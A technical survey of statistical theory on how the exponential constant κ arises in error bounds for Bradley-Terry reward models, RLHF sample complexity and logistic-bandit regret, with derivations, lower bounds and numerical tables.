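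*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* contains a formula that can lead to either κ or κ². It studies reward models built from neural networks and bounds the margin error by a constant times

(√p + √q)/(p̃(1 − p̃)),

multiplied by a term that shrinks as the data grow. Here p̃ is some probability between the true p and the fitted q. The numerator comes from writing p − q as (√p + √q)(√p − √q), and its size depends on which response p and q refer to. At a margin of 5, using the favored response makes the whole factor about 300, or 2κ. Using the underdog makes it about 25, or 2√κ, because the square roots of its winning probabilities are small. Both choices are legitimate, since D bounds the difference of square roots for either response. After squaring, the favored response gives a factor of order κ² and the underdog gives one of order κ.

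With either choice, the factor diverges as the preference probability approaches 0 or 1. The paper concludes that annotators should compare responses that are relatively close in reward. Its convergence theorem also assumes that the share of pairs in which either response wins with probability below t is at most a constant times t^a, for some a ≥ 0. When a is positive, this means nearly certain pairs must be rare.

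### What the factor costs in comparisons

Combining the angle derivation with the MLE guarantee, average D² ≤ 2 log(N/α)/n, gives

average δ² ≤ π²κ log(N/α)/n,

for N candidate reward functions, n comparisons and a failure probability of α. To guarantee a root-mean-square margin error of at most t on pairs like those in the data, it is enough to have

n ≥ π²κ log(N/α)/t².

A proof that uses the difference in probability can apply (p − q)² ≤ D² and then multiply by κ², which gives n ≥ 2κ² log(N/α)/t². The table compares the two for t = 1, a million candidates and a 5% failure probability.

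| R | 2κ | κ²/2 | Comparisons, with κ | Comparisons, with κ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 13 | 844 | 870 |
| 2 | 19 | 45 | 1,580 | 3,050 |
| 3 | 44 | 245 | 3,670 | 16,500 |
| 5 | 301 | 11,300 | 25,000 | 761,000 |
| 8 | 5,970 | 4.4 million | 495,000 | 299 million |
| 10 | 44,100 | 243 million | 3.65 million | 16.3 billion |

Halving the target error quadruples every entry in the last two columns. For large R, adding 1 to the reward range multiplies the number of comparisons by about 2.7 in the column with κ and by about 7.4 in the column with κ². At R = 8, the better proof requires half a million comparisons, a large but conceivable dataset, while the other requires 299 million.

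Expressing rewards in units of their range does not remove the exponential factor. For a target error of a tenth of the range, t is 1 at R = 10 and 0.5 at R = 5. The bound with κ then requires 3.65 million comparisons at R = 10 and 100,000 at R = 5, so doubling the range multiplies the requirement by about 37.

All of these numbers are sufficient for the guarantee, but they can be far larger than necessary for a particular dataset, because the constant κ applies the slope at the edge of the range to every pair, even pairs far from it. For example, again with R = 8, a true margin of 0 and a fitted margin of 3 give an excess log-loss of 0.855 nats. The actual error is 3, but even the curvature derivation only bounds it by 71. Bounds that use the slope at each pair's true margin can be much tighter for such pairs.

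## Which reward range sets the constant?

The derivations so far bound every margin, true or fitted, by a single number R, used in place of three different ranges. The true range is the largest margin between any two responses to the same prompt under the true rewards. The class range is the largest such margin under any reward function in the class. The data range is the largest true margin among the pairs that annotators compared.

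The three ranges can differ widely. A neural network with no cap on its output has an infinite class range, even if people's preferences are never stronger than 95 to 5. A dataset of closely matched pairs has a small data range, even if some responses to the same prompts would beat others almost every time. Setting R to the largest of the three is valid, but κ grows exponentially with R, so a high cap on the class's rewards can make the bound useless.

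Some analyses bound the true function and the candidates in separate assumptions. Kwémou (2012), in *Non-asymptotic Oracle Inequalities for the Lasso and Group Lasso*, does this for logistic regression where the log-odds, which correspond to the margin, are an unknown function of the inputs. Kwémou notes that excess log-loss can also be converted to squared error if the candidates are only assumed to stay within a fixed distance of the true function.

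*Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes, 2021) defines three constants for a learner that repeatedly picks an action and sees a yes/no outcome. The largest is the reciprocal of the sigmoid's smallest slope over all actions and all parameter vectors of length up to S. The next still covers all the actions but fixes the parameters at their true values, and the smallest uses those true values with only the best action. If the actions fill a ball of radius 1, the true parameter vector has length 3 and S is 8, the largest constant is 2,983 and the other two are both 22.

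### How fast the slope can change

A bound that uses the slope at the true margin has to limit how quickly that slope can fall on the way to the fitted margin. Differentiating the slope gives

σ''(z) = σ'(z)(1 − 2σ(z)).

The factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, so |σ''(z)| ≤ σ'(z). This property is called self-concordance. The logistic loss does not satisfy the older version that optimization theorists use to analyze Newton's method. *Self-concordant analysis for logistic regression* (Bach, 2009) replaces that version with a condition the logistic loss does satisfy, which is that the third derivative is at most a constant times the second. For one pair, the second derivative of the log-loss is σ', so the condition becomes the inequality above.

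Self-concordance means that the logarithm of the slope changes by at most 1 per unit of margin. Moving a distance s from the true margin can therefore shrink the slope by at most a factor of e^s:

σ'(Δ* ± s) ≥ σ'(Δ*)e^(−s).

The excess log-loss is an integral of the slope between the two margins,

excess log-loss = ∫₀^|δ| (|δ| − s) σ'(Δ* ± s) ds,

with a plus sign if the fitted margin is above the true one and a minus sign if it is below. Inserting the lower bound on the slope and integrating gives

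excess log-loss ≥ σ'(Δ*)(e^(−|δ|) + |δ| − 1).

Abeille and colleagues simplify the right side using e^(−a) ≥ (2 − a)/(2 + a), which holds for every a ≥ 0. The result is

excess log-loss ≥ σ'(Δ*)δ²/(2 + |δ|).

For small errors this is close to ½σ'(Δ*)δ², the usual quadratic approximation. For large errors it grows in proportion to |δ| rather than δ².

Only the local slope σ'(Δ*) can be exponentially small, and it depends on the true margin alone. For a single pair, the class range can drop out completely. Writing u for the excess log-loss divided by σ'(Δ*) and solving for the error gives

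|δ| ≤ √(2u) + u,

with no cap on the fitted margin. The class range returns in a bound on the squared error, δ² ≤ (2 + |δ|)u, because |δ| can be as large as the true margin plus the class range. But it enters only linearly.

The gain is large for pairs far from saturation. With R = 8, a true margin of 0 and a fitted margin of 3, the curvature derivation bounds the error by 71, the exponential form of the new inequality by 4.4, and Abeille and colleagues' simpler form by 4.8. Regret analyses rely on the same property. In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026), for instance, κ appears only in a lower-order term.

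### Overshooting and undershooting

Swapping the true and fitted margins changes the excess log-loss. If the true margin is 5 and the model fits 8, the excess is 0.0137 nats, compared with 0.0054 nats in the earlier example, where the true margin was 8 and the fit was 5. The model now predicts 3 upsets in every 10,000 comparisons when about 67 occur. The excess is larger because each unexpected upset adds a large loss, and there are many of them.

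The self-concordance bound is almost exact when the model overshoots. For a true margin of 5 and a fitted margin of 8, the bound is 0.0136 nats and the actual value is 0.0137. The bound is this tight because the sigmoid's slope falls by nearly a factor of e per unit of overshoot, which is the worst case the derivation allows.

Log-loss keeps growing however far the model overshoots the true margin. Once the fitted margin is large, each further unit adds an amount close to the true upset probability, because the model is penalized for its confidence only when an upset occurs. The squared probability error and the squared Hellinger distance level off, as the table shows for a true margin of 1.

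| Fitted margin | Excess log-loss (nats) | Squared probability error | D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.0224 | 0.037 |
| 4 | 0.512 | 0.0630 | 0.166 |
| 8 | 1.570 | 0.0721 | 0.271 |
| 16 | 3.721 | 0.0723 | 0.290 |

Raising the fitted margin from 8 to 16 more than doubles the excess log-loss but increases the squared probability error by only 0.2%. A proof that uses only the difference in probability therefore loses most of the distinction between these two fits. If it then divides by the smallest sigmoid slope in the class, its constant grows exponentially with the class's reward range, even when every true margin is moderate.

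Undershooting is easier to bound. If the fitted margin is closer to zero than the true one, the slope everywhere between them is at least σ'(Δ*), so the excess log-loss is at least ½σ'(Δ*)δ². More generally, the slope stays at or above σ'(Δ*) until the margin is larger in absolute size than the true one, and then falls by at most a factor of e per unit. Putting this into the integral gives

δ² ≤ (2 + h) × excess log-loss/σ'(Δ*),

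where h is the amount by which |Δ̂| exceeds |Δ*|, or zero if it does not. When the class range equals the true margin, h is zero and the factor is 2κ, as in the curvature derivation. When the class range is larger, this bound is far better than 2κ. The table compares the two factors for a pair with a given true margin.

| True margin | Class range | 2κ, with R equal to the class range | (2 + h)/σ'(Δ*), with h at its largest |
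|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 44 | 44 |
| 3 | 8 | 5,970 | 155 |
| 3 | 16 | 17.8 million | 332 |
| 8 | 8 | 5,970 | 5,970 |
| 8 | 16 | 17.8 million | 29,800 |

Doubling the class range from 8 to 16 multiplies the worst-case factor by about 3,000, but it multiplies the local factor by only 2.1 at a true margin of 3 and by 5 at a true margin of 8. Raising the true margin from 3 to 8 increases the local factor much more than doubling the range does, because it changes the sigmoid's slope.

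The guarantee for the MLE controls D² rather than excess log-loss, and D² levels off. The class range still stays out of the exponent. The angle arcsin √σ(z) moves at a rate of ½√σ'(z), so self-concordance lets that rate fall by at most a factor of √e per unit. Integrating, and then using the earlier inequality between the angle and D, gives

δ² ≤ (π²/8)(2 + |δ|)² D²/σ'(Δ*).

The class range now enters as a square.

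*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) separates the ranges in a similar way. It studies training that repeatedly collects new comparisons from the latest policy. A looser inequality for differences between sigmoids would have put a factor of e^(2γR̄) in its bound, where R̄ limits the policy class and γ is a scale constant. The paper's tighter inequality replaces this with a factor quadratic in R̄. With enough data, a first bound then shows that the error is much smaller than the maximum possible for the policy class, and substituting this smaller error gives a better bound. Repeating the step leaves only a logarithmic dependence on R̄. The final bound still has a factor of e^(4γR), where R is a separate range.

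### From one pair to a dataset

Averaging the inequality over pairs gives

average of σ'(Δ*)δ² ≤ (2 + B) × excess log-loss,

where B is the largest margin error on any pair. Kwémou proves an inequality of this kind, with the weights taken at the true function. Log-loss therefore controls a weighted squared error in which each pair's weight is its local slope. A pair with a true margin of 1 has a weight of 0.197 and a pair with a true margin of 8 has a weight of 0.0003, so the first counts almost 600 times as much.

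Suppose 90% of the pairs in a dataset have a true margin of 1 and the other 10% have a true margin of 8. The true preference probabilities have a log-loss of 0.524 nats, nearly all of it from the first group. Say a reward model has a log-loss of 0.534 nats, an excess of 0.01.

If the whole excess comes from the first group, each of those pairs contributes 0.011 nats. The fitted margin is then about 0.67 or 1.35, so the error is about a third of a unit. If the whole excess comes from the second group, each pair contributes 0.1 nats, because there are one-ninth as many pairs. The model could then fit a margin of about 2.2 instead of 8, giving the better response a 90% chance of winning when its true chance is 99.97%. The root-mean-square margin error over the whole dataset would be about 1.8.

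The model could also overshoot. On the second group, each extra unit of margin adds only about 0.0003 nats of loss per pair, so the same excess loss would allow a fitted margin of 307. Only a limit on the class rules this out. With a class range of 8, the model can't overshoot on these pairs, and the worst fit is a margin of 2.2.

Unlike the average squared error, the average absolute error can be bounded without the class range. Because a²/(2 + a) is convex in a, Jensen's inequality extends the bound √(2u) + u from one pair to the average of |δ|, where u is the overall excess log-loss divided by the smallest local slope in the data. The bound still depends on the data range, because one heavily saturated group is enough to make the smallest slope tiny.

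The example lets the two groups have unrelated errors. In a model with few parameters, the unsaturated pairs can also constrain the saturated ones. Suppose only the overall scale of the rewards is unknown, and the true margins follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 8. About 5% of pairs then have absolute margins above 16, where 2κ is 17.8 million. But if every fitted margin is 1% too large, the average squared margin error is only about 860 times the excess log-loss. Much of the scale error is detectable from the 38% of pairs with margins between −4 and 4, and the same parameter sets all the other margins.

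*Beyond Least-Squares* (Marteau-Ferey, Ostrovskii and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier analysis of logistic regression by Ostrovskii and Bach, in which the curvature constant is exponential in the worst case but grows only polynomially when the features are normally distributed. In such a model, the largest margin in the data matters less than whether enough unsaturated pairs inform every parameter.

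### Constants that depend on the data

Several papers replace κ with a constant that reflects the particular problem. They differ in what someone would have to know to calculate it.

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) evaluates the curvature at the parameters of the expert who supplies the preferences. The resulting factor is never larger than the worst-case one, and it is exponentially smaller when the expert's scores on the compared items span much less than the permitted range. But calculating it requires the expert's parameters, which the comparisons are used to estimate. We can therefore use the factor to explain why learning was easy, but not to certify a reward model in advance.

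In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026), the same difficulty affects the algorithm itself, which explores for a fixed number of rounds and then commits to a policy. If the link between scores and preferences is self-concordant, the analysis can use the curvature at the true parameters instead of the worst case. But the best number of exploration rounds depends on that curvature, so a user would need a reasonable estimate of it before starting.

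Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, improve on Zhu and colleagues in a different respect. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues' error bound contains terms that remain however much data there is. The newer bound goes to zero as the number of comparisons n grows. Its constant ζ is the smallest slope over the compared pairs and over every parameter vector in the class, so the class range is still in the exponent. For linear rewards with d parameters and no regularization, the bound on the root-mean-square margin error is

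(1/ζ)√((d + 2√(d log(2/α)) + 2 log(2/α))/n),

where α is the failure probability. With 100 parameters, 10,000 comparisons and a 5% failure probability, this is 0.61 if the class range on those pairs is 1. If it is 8, the bound is 360, far above the largest possible error of 16.

This result also requires the data to inform every direction in parameter space. A reward model with a constant added to its output would fail that condition, because the constant is a per-prompt shift. The network in the paper's experiment has no such term. In one version of the theorem, the condition applies at the learned parameters, which makes it computable. A user would still need ζ and limits on the parameters and on the reward function's derivatives. For nonlinear rewards, the theorem also requires the parameter limit to be small enough and n to exceed an unspecified threshold.

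The fitted margin itself is always known, and starting the self-concordance calculation there gives

excess log-loss ≥ σ'(Δ̂)(1 − (1 + |δ|)e^(−|δ|)).

This bound complements the one based on the true slope because it is nearly exact for undershooting. With a true margin of 8, a fitted margin of 5 and an excess of 0.0054 nats, it limits the error to 3.05, and the actual error is 3. The bound based on the true slope, without a class range, gives 17. However, the right side of the new bound never exceeds σ'(Δ̂), so if the excess log-loss on the pair could be larger than that, the bound does not limit the error at all. A user needs a good bound on the excess for that pair, which an average over the dataset may not provide.

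*Learning What to Recommend* (Liu, Bakhtiari and colleagues, 2026) uses a more cautious estimate of the slope. Its algorithm for logistic bandits keeps a confidence set of parameter vectors that fit the data so far. For each action it tries, it uses the smallest slope that any vector in the set implies. The estimate starts near the worst case and improves as the set shrinks. The algorithm requires a known upper bound on the length of the true parameter vector, and the confidence set is valid only if the outcomes follow the logistic model.

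*Condition Number Analysis of Logistic Regression* (Freund, Grigas and Mazumder, 2018) bounds the MLE without capping the true parameters. It defines a labeled dataset's degree of non-separability as the smallest average amount by which the margins of any linear model of length 1 fall on the wrong side of the labels. If this degree is positive, the length of the MLE is at most the lowest achievable log-loss divided by the degree. The features and labels alone therefore limit how large the fitted margins can be, and so how small the sigmoid's slope can get at the MLE.

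For one pair compared many times, the degree is the share of upsets. At a true margin of 5, that share is about 0.0067 and the lowest log-loss is about 0.040 nats, so the fitted margin is at most 6.0. Freund and colleagues' bound on the curvature replaces the lowest log-loss with log 2, its value when all rewards are equal. This raises the limit on the margin from 6 to 104 and lowers the guaranteed slope to ¼e^(−104), while the actual slope is 0.0066. For data with few upsets, the replacement makes the bound far more pessimistic than κ.

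Without any upsets, the degree is zero and the MLE does not exist, because raising the fitted margin always lowers the log-loss. This is common for saturated pairs. At a true margin of 8, a thousand comparisons have about a 72% chance of containing no upset. If the class has a cap, the best fit for such a pair on its own is the cap itself, so with a class range of 16, the fitted margin would be 16 when the true margin is 8.

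## Is the exponential factor real or an artefact of the proof?

The upper bounds derived so far give sufficient numbers of comparisons, but far fewer might be enough. The simplest case to check is the margin of a single pair, estimated only from labels on that pair.

### A pair with no upsets

If n labels include k upsets, the MLE of the margin is log((n − k)/k), which is infinite when there are no upsets unless the margin is capped. At a true margin of 8, 1,000 labels will probably include no upsets, and it takes about 8,900 labels to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

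A run of 1,000 labels without an upset gives a lower limit on the margin, because its probability would be less than 5% if the margin were below 5.8. But it gives no upper limit, since its probability is 72% at a margin of 8 and almost 100% at a margin of 20 or 200.

Developers can still get a finite estimate by capping the rewards or penalizing large ones. Li and Xu (2026) point out in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* that the strength of the penalty largely determines the size of the estimate. For 1,000 labels without an upset, adding ½z² to the total log-loss of a margin z gives an estimate of 5.2, and a penalty a hundred times weaker gives 9.3. Firth's correction, a standard statistical remedy that here amounts to crediting each response with an extra half a win, gives 7.6. These labels would give the same three estimates even if the true margin were 20.

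### A limit on unbiased estimates

The Cramér–Rao bound limits how precise an unbiased estimate can be. Let y be 1 if the first response wins and 0 if it loses. The derivative of one label's log-likelihood with respect to the margin Δ is y − σ(Δ). At the true margin Δ*, this derivative has mean zero and variance σ'(Δ*), so the sum S of the derivatives over n independent labels has variance nσ'(Δ*).

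Now take any estimate T whose average equals the true margin at Δ* and changes at the same rate as the margin there. The covariance of T and S is the rate at which T's average changes with the margin, which is 1. A squared covariance never exceeds the product of the two variances, so

Var(T) ≥ 1/(nσ'(Δ*)).

If n labels compare the same two responses, any unbiased estimate of their reward margin Δ has variance at least 1/(nσ′(Δ)), where σ is the sigmoid. At a margin of R, this bound equals κ/n, where κ = 1/σ′(R). With 1,000 labels, the standard error is at least 0.06 at a margin of 0 and 1.7 at a margin of 8.

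Li and Xu state the bound for several parameters at once, and for estimates that are unbiased only locally, as T is here. No estimate from n labels can be unbiased at every margin, because its average is a polynomial in the win probability, while the log-odds are not. The bound does not apply to biased methods. For example, a method that ignores the labels and always returns 8 has zero variance and is exactly right when the margin is 8.

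### Two margins that give the same labels

To make the argument cover every method, we can require a method to work whether the true margin is R or R + 1. We generate the labels for both cases from the same uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, recording an upset whenever the number is below the upset probability. The two labels differ only when the number falls between the two upset probabilities, which happens with probability σ(R + 1) − σ(R), at most σ'(R) = 1/κ.

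Over n labels, the two sequences are therefore identical with probability at least 1 − n/κ. When they are identical, a method returns the same estimate in both cases, and that estimate is off by at least ½ from either R or R + 1. With κ/2 labels, the sequences are identical with probability at least ½. So at one of the two margins, the method is wrong by ½ or more with probability at least ¼.

| Margin R | Chance of no upset in 1,000 labels | Smallest standard error of an unbiased estimate, 1,000 labels | Number of labels at which R and R + 1 still give identical labels half the time |
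|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | almost 0 | 0.15 | 23 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.39 | 164 |
| 8 | 72% | 1.7 | 3,270 |
| 10 | 96% | 4.7 | 24,200 |

A similar argument shows how the number of labels needed depends on the target error. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between one label at margin R and one at margin R + t is at most ½σ'(R)t², by the same expansion that gave the upper bound with κ. The total divergence over κ/t² labels is therefore at most ½. By Pinsker's inequality, any method with that many labels has an error of at least t/2 with probability at least ¼ at one of the two margins.

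The number of labels needed to estimate a large margin directly therefore grows at least like κ/t². The number that the earlier Hellinger distance argument showed to be sufficient has the same dependence on κ and t, so one factor of κ is real for this task.

### The second factor

In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin convert preferences into rewards that an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can use. When a trajectory's reward is uncertain, they have people compare the trajectory many times with a fixed one. They assume the link between margins and probabilities is known and its slope stays above a positive constant over the reward range. For the sigmoid, the largest such constant is 1/κ, and the number of labels they request per pair grows like κ².

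The second factor of κ in κ² is an artefact of the proof. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error in the observed share of wins using only the fact that each label is 0 or 1. Like Pinsker's inequality in the earlier derivation of κ², it doesn't account for how little the labels of a lopsided pair vary. For a reward range of 8, a target error of 1 and a 5% failure probability, the proof requires 131 million labels. Calculating the binomial probabilities directly shows that 20,000 are enough at a true margin of 8, even for the plain log-odds estimate.

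Wang and colleagues justify their slope assumption by proving that without a lower bound on the slope, the best policy can be impossible to identify. Their proof uses a step function as the link, so the better outcome always wins. There are three outcomes, and people always prefer the first to the second and the second to the third. One action leads to the first or third outcome with equal probability, and the other always leads to the second. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit these preferences perfectly, and so do 1, 0 and −0.5. The first action's average reward is −0.25 under the first set of rewards and 0.25 under the second, while the other action's reward is 0 under both, so no number of comparisons can determine which action is better.

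This shows that some slope is necessary, because a step is flat everywhere except at its jump. It doesn't show that a factor of κ², or even κ, is unavoidable with a sigmoid. A sigmoid's slope is positive at every finite margin, so with enough labels the comparisons would determine all the margins.

But the example does have a sigmoid version in which choosing the wrong action loses 4 units of reward. Let the rewards be either 8, 0 and −16 or 16, 0 and −8, so that the gamble is worth −4 or 4 on average and the certain outcome is worth 0. Every comparison has a margin of at least 8, and 1,000 labels are the same in both cases at least 71% of the time. The better action here depends on the sizes of the margins, because the learner chooses between a gamble and a certain outcome and has no outcomes of intermediate reward to compare.

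### Sets of items

Gao, Shen and Zhang (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, study the same question for a large set of items, such as teams in a tournament, where each item has its own score and people compare randomly chosen pairs. The variance of an item's fitted score is approximately one over the sum of the local slopes across all of that item's comparisons. This is the single-pair formula with the slopes summed over opponents, and it contains one inverse slope, not its square. They also prove that no estimator can have a smaller total squared error to leading order, even with rough prior knowledge of the scores. Their theorems assume that the gap between the best and worst items' scores stays bounded as the number of items grows.

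An inefficient estimator can also add to the error. The spectral method, a popular alternative to the MLE, simulates a walk that tends to move from losers to winners and scores each item by how often the walk visits it. If an item faces equally strong opponents half the time and opponents 3 points stronger the other half, Gao and colleagues' formulas give the spectral method almost three times the variance of the MLE.

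Bong and Rinaldo let the gap grow. They start from a condition due to Ernst Zermelo and Lester Ford. The MLE is finite and unique exactly when, for every split of the items into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. With a single pair, both responses must have won at least once. In a larger set, the weakest item doesn't have to beat the strongest directly, as long as a chain of wins leads from it to the strongest.

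Bong and Rinaldo show that if people compare all pairs of d items equally often, κ(d − 1) log d comparisons in total are enough for this condition to hold with probability at least 1 − 2/√d. With one comparison per pair, the range can be up to about 4.3 for 1,000 items and 8.4 for 100,000. The permitted range therefore grows only a little more slowly than the logarithm of the number of items.

A 2016 bound by Nihar Shah and colleagues limits the average squared margin error over the compared pairs, but it requires a known cap on the scores and contains κ². Bong and Rinaldo point out that this dependence on the range is worse than in Shah and colleagues' own lower bound. Bong and Rinaldo's bound needs no cap, and its factor depends on the gaps between compared items instead of the gap between the best and worst items. For example, suppose the scores are evenly spaced over a range of 8 and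 people compare only items at most an eighth of the ranking apart, so that no compared pair has a margin above 1. The exponential factor in the limit on the total squared error of the scores then falls from e^16, or about 8.9 million, to e², or about 7.4. The exponent is still twice the largest compared margin, so the exponential factor is still squared. For large errors, the bound also limits a quantity that grows linearly with the error instead of quadratically.

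Li and Xu study scores that are weighted sums of known features. They assume a bound only on the true margins of the compared pairs and place no cap on the MLE. They write B = e^R, where R is the data range. Once the number of comparisons N exceeds a threshold proportional to B³, the MLE is finite and unique with high probability. The leading term in its largest squared margin error on the compared pairs is then proportional to B/N, which again contains a single exponential factor.

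Their lower bounds on the error contain no exponential factor when N is large. This is probably because the proof uses only an upper limit on the slope, which treats every label as if it were as informative as one on an evenly matched pair. The upper and lower bounds therefore agree only up to factors of B and logarithms. A separate result shows that for any fixed N, the worst-case error of every estimator goes to infinity as B does, but it doesn't give the rate.

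When the data repeat a single pair, the two-margin argument settles the rate by showing that a squared error of order B/N is unavoidable. The B³ threshold is also much higher than needed in this case, because the MLE is finite once both responses have won, which takes on the order of B labels. At R = 8, B is about 3,000 and B³ is about 26 billion.

### Is the dependence intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model?

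In a footnote to their main theorem, Xie and colleagues call exponential dependence on the reward range "an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model". The theorem bounds how far the trained policy's KL-regularized reward falls short of the best possible. After T rounds of comparisons, the bound is proportional to e^(2R)/√T, so the number of rounds needed to guarantee a given shortfall grows like e^(4R), apart from smaller factors. To support their claim, they say that all earlier guarantees also have an exponential factor. But those guarantees are upper bounds, so the factor could come from a shared method of proof.

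The same paper does prove an exponential lower bound, but in a different quantity and for online DPO, which repeatedly collects comparisons between responses from its latest policy. With only two possible responses, Xie and colleagues construct a reference model for which this method can fail to find a near-optimal policy for ½exp(1/(8β)) rounds, where β is the weight of the KL penalty. At β = 0.01 that is about 134,000 rounds. The method fails because the reference model almost never produces the better response, so people rarely get to compare it. The proof does not depend on saturation of the sigmoid.

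The two-margin argument does support a narrower version of the footnote. Estimating a large margin by comparing the two responses directly requires on the order of e^R labels, whatever the method. This requirement is far below e^(4R), and it doesn't apply to margins inferred from comparisons with other responses.

It also doesn't show that finding a good policy is hard. Chen and colleagues read the footnote as a conjecture that the exponential factor might be unavoidable, and they refute it for that task with a different algorithm. When a policy only has to choose between two responses, a large margin makes the choice easier. At a margin of 8, a single label identifies the better response with 99.97% probability. At a margin of 0.1, a majority vote needs about 1,100 labels to be right 95% of the time, but a wrong choice lowers the reward by only 0.1.

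## Why does the constant nearly vanish from regret in logistic bandits?

When the reward margin between two options is large, its size is hard to measure but the better option is easy to pick. Theorists have worked out the consequences in most detail for logistic bandits, where a learner repeatedly picks an action and sees a yes or a no, such as whether a user clicks on an advertisement. Each action has a known feature vector x, and the probability of a yes is σ(x·θ*) for an unknown parameter vector θ*. The score x·θ* acts like a reward margin against a fixed alternative with a reward of zero.

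If the best action has score z* and the action in round t has score z_t, the learner's regret after T rounds is the sum over rounds of

σ(z*) − σ(z_t).

Theorists of logistic bandits almost always measure regret in probability, as the expected number of yeses the learner loses by not picking the best action every time. An error where the sigmoid is flat adds little to regret measured this way, so the exponential constant can drop out of the main part of the regret. Suppose the learner picks an action whose score is 3 below the best. If the best score is 3, the learner loses 0.45 yeses per round, but if it is 8, the loss is only 0.006. Measured in reward, the loss is 3 per round in both cases.

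*Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Faury, Abeille and colleagues, 2020) defines κ as the largest value of 1/σ'(x·θ) over all actions x and all parameter vectors θ that the learner considers possible. This is the inverse-slope constant, with R equal to the largest absolute score that any such x and θ produce. κ is at least exp(max |x·θ*|), so a single action that almost always or almost never gets a yes makes it large. The paper's example is an advertisement with a click rate of 1 in 1,000, for which κ is about 1,000.

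### How κ left the leading term

In 2010, Filippi, Cappé and colleagues analysed the GLM-UCB algorithm in *Parametric Bandits*. It estimates each action's probability of a yes by maximum likelihood, adds a bonus for uncertainty and picks the action with the highest total. If every bonus is at least as large as the error in the estimated probability, the regret is at most twice the sum of the bonuses for the chosen actions. A tight regret bound therefore needs a tight bound on the errors in probability.

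Filippi and colleagues proved a regret bound proportional to κd√T for d features, ignoring logarithms. The κ enters because the proof divides by the sigmoid's smallest slope to turn label noise into an error in the score, then multiplies by the largest slope, ¼, to turn that into an error in probability. Faury and colleagues point out that the sigmoid does not have both slopes at the same point, so at least one of these steps is loose.

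Suppose the learner picks one action with a score of 8 in each of n = 1,000 rounds, and κ, the inverse slope at that score, is 2,983. The table shows three ways of calculating the typical error in the estimated probability. In all three, dividing this error by the slope at 8 gives the error in the score.

| Label noise assumed | Slope used to return to a probability | Formula | Error in probability |
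|---|---|---|---|
| That of a fair coin | ¼ | κ/(8√n) | 12 |
| Actual noise at a score of 8 | ¼ | √κ/(4√n) | 0.43 |
| Actual noise at a score of 8 | 0.00034, the slope at 8 | 1/√(κn) | 0.0006 |

The last row is correct, and its error shrinks as κ grows. The first row gives an impossible error for a probability.

Filippi and colleagues already had an asymptotic argument for √κ instead of κ. They used a correspondingly smaller bonus in their experiments, because the bonus from their proof performed poorly. Ten years later, Faury and colleagues proved a regret bound of order √κ·d√T for an algorithm called Logistic-UCB-1. For another, Logistic-UCB-2, they proved a bound of order

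d√T·log T + κd²(log T)²,

in which κ no longer multiplies √T.

The step from κ to √κ relies on a concentration inequality that uses each label's variance. Let ε_s be the label in round s minus its probability. The error in the estimate of θ* depends on the sum of the vectors ε_s x_s. Older inequalities bound this sum relative to the matrix V = Σ x_s x_sᵀ, which gives every label the same weight. Faury and colleagues bound it relative to H = Σ σ'(x_s·θ*) x_s x_sᵀ, which weights each label by its variance. (Both matrices also include a regularization term.) The older inequalities can give a bound in terms of H, but only by using the fact that H is at least V/κ, which loosens the bound by a factor of √κ. The new inequality, a vector version of Bernstein's, avoids this factor. H is also the curvature of the total log-loss at θ*, so the inequality leads directly to a confidence set for θ*.

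Logistic-UCB-2 removes the remaining √κ by using the local slope. For an estimate θ, let e = x·(θ* − θ) be the error in an action's score. Then

σ(x·θ*) − σ(x·θ) = σ'(x·θ)e + ½σ''(ξ)e²

for some score ξ between the two. The linear term contains the slope at the action's own estimated score, so it needs no κ. The quadratic term does bring in κ, because the proof bounds e² using the smallest slope, but this term shrinks faster. If e falls like 1/√t, the linear terms add up to about 2√T over T rounds, while the quadratic terms add up to only about log T. Self-concordance limits how much the slope at the estimate can differ from the slope at θ*.

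For a million rounds and κ = 1,000, the three bounds are 1,000,000, about 32,000 and 2,000 lost clicks, ignoring constants, dimensions and logarithms. The first is useless because a learner can't lose more than one click per round. The third is much better, but its κ term still matters once we restore the dimension and the logarithms. With 10 features, the √T term overtakes the κ term only after about 60 billion rounds.

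### Why a flat best action lowers regret

The regret of Abeille and colleagues' algorithm is of order d√(T/κ*), up to logarithms, plus a term for a transitory phase. Here κ* = 1/σ'(z*) is the inverse slope of the sigmoid at the best action. The constant is now in the denominator, so in the long run a flatter sigmoid at the best action means less regret.

A flatter sigmoid makes scores harder to estimate, which multiplies the typical error in the score by √κ*, but it also divides the resulting error in probability by κ*. Together, these effects divide the regret by √κ*. In the proof, the main term is d times the square root of the sum of the slopes at the chosen actions. Replacing every slope with ¼ gives d√T, as in the earlier bound. But a good learner mostly picks actions close to the best one, where the slope is about 1/κ*, so the sum is about T/κ*. If the best advertisement has a click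 rate of 1 in 100, κ* is about 101, and √(T/κ*) is about 100 clicks in a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for √T.

Abeille and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound when the actions fill the surface of a ball and T is at least d²κ*: every algorithm has regret of at least order d√(T/κ*), either for θ* or for some parameter vector close to it. A learner with low regret mostly picks actions near the best one, so it learns little about directions at right angles to θ*. Ignoring the dimension, it cannot use the labels to rule out alternatives whose squared distance from θ* is about √(κ*/T). Acting on the wrong vector adds regret of about this squared distance divided by κ* in each round, or about √(T/κ*) over T rounds.

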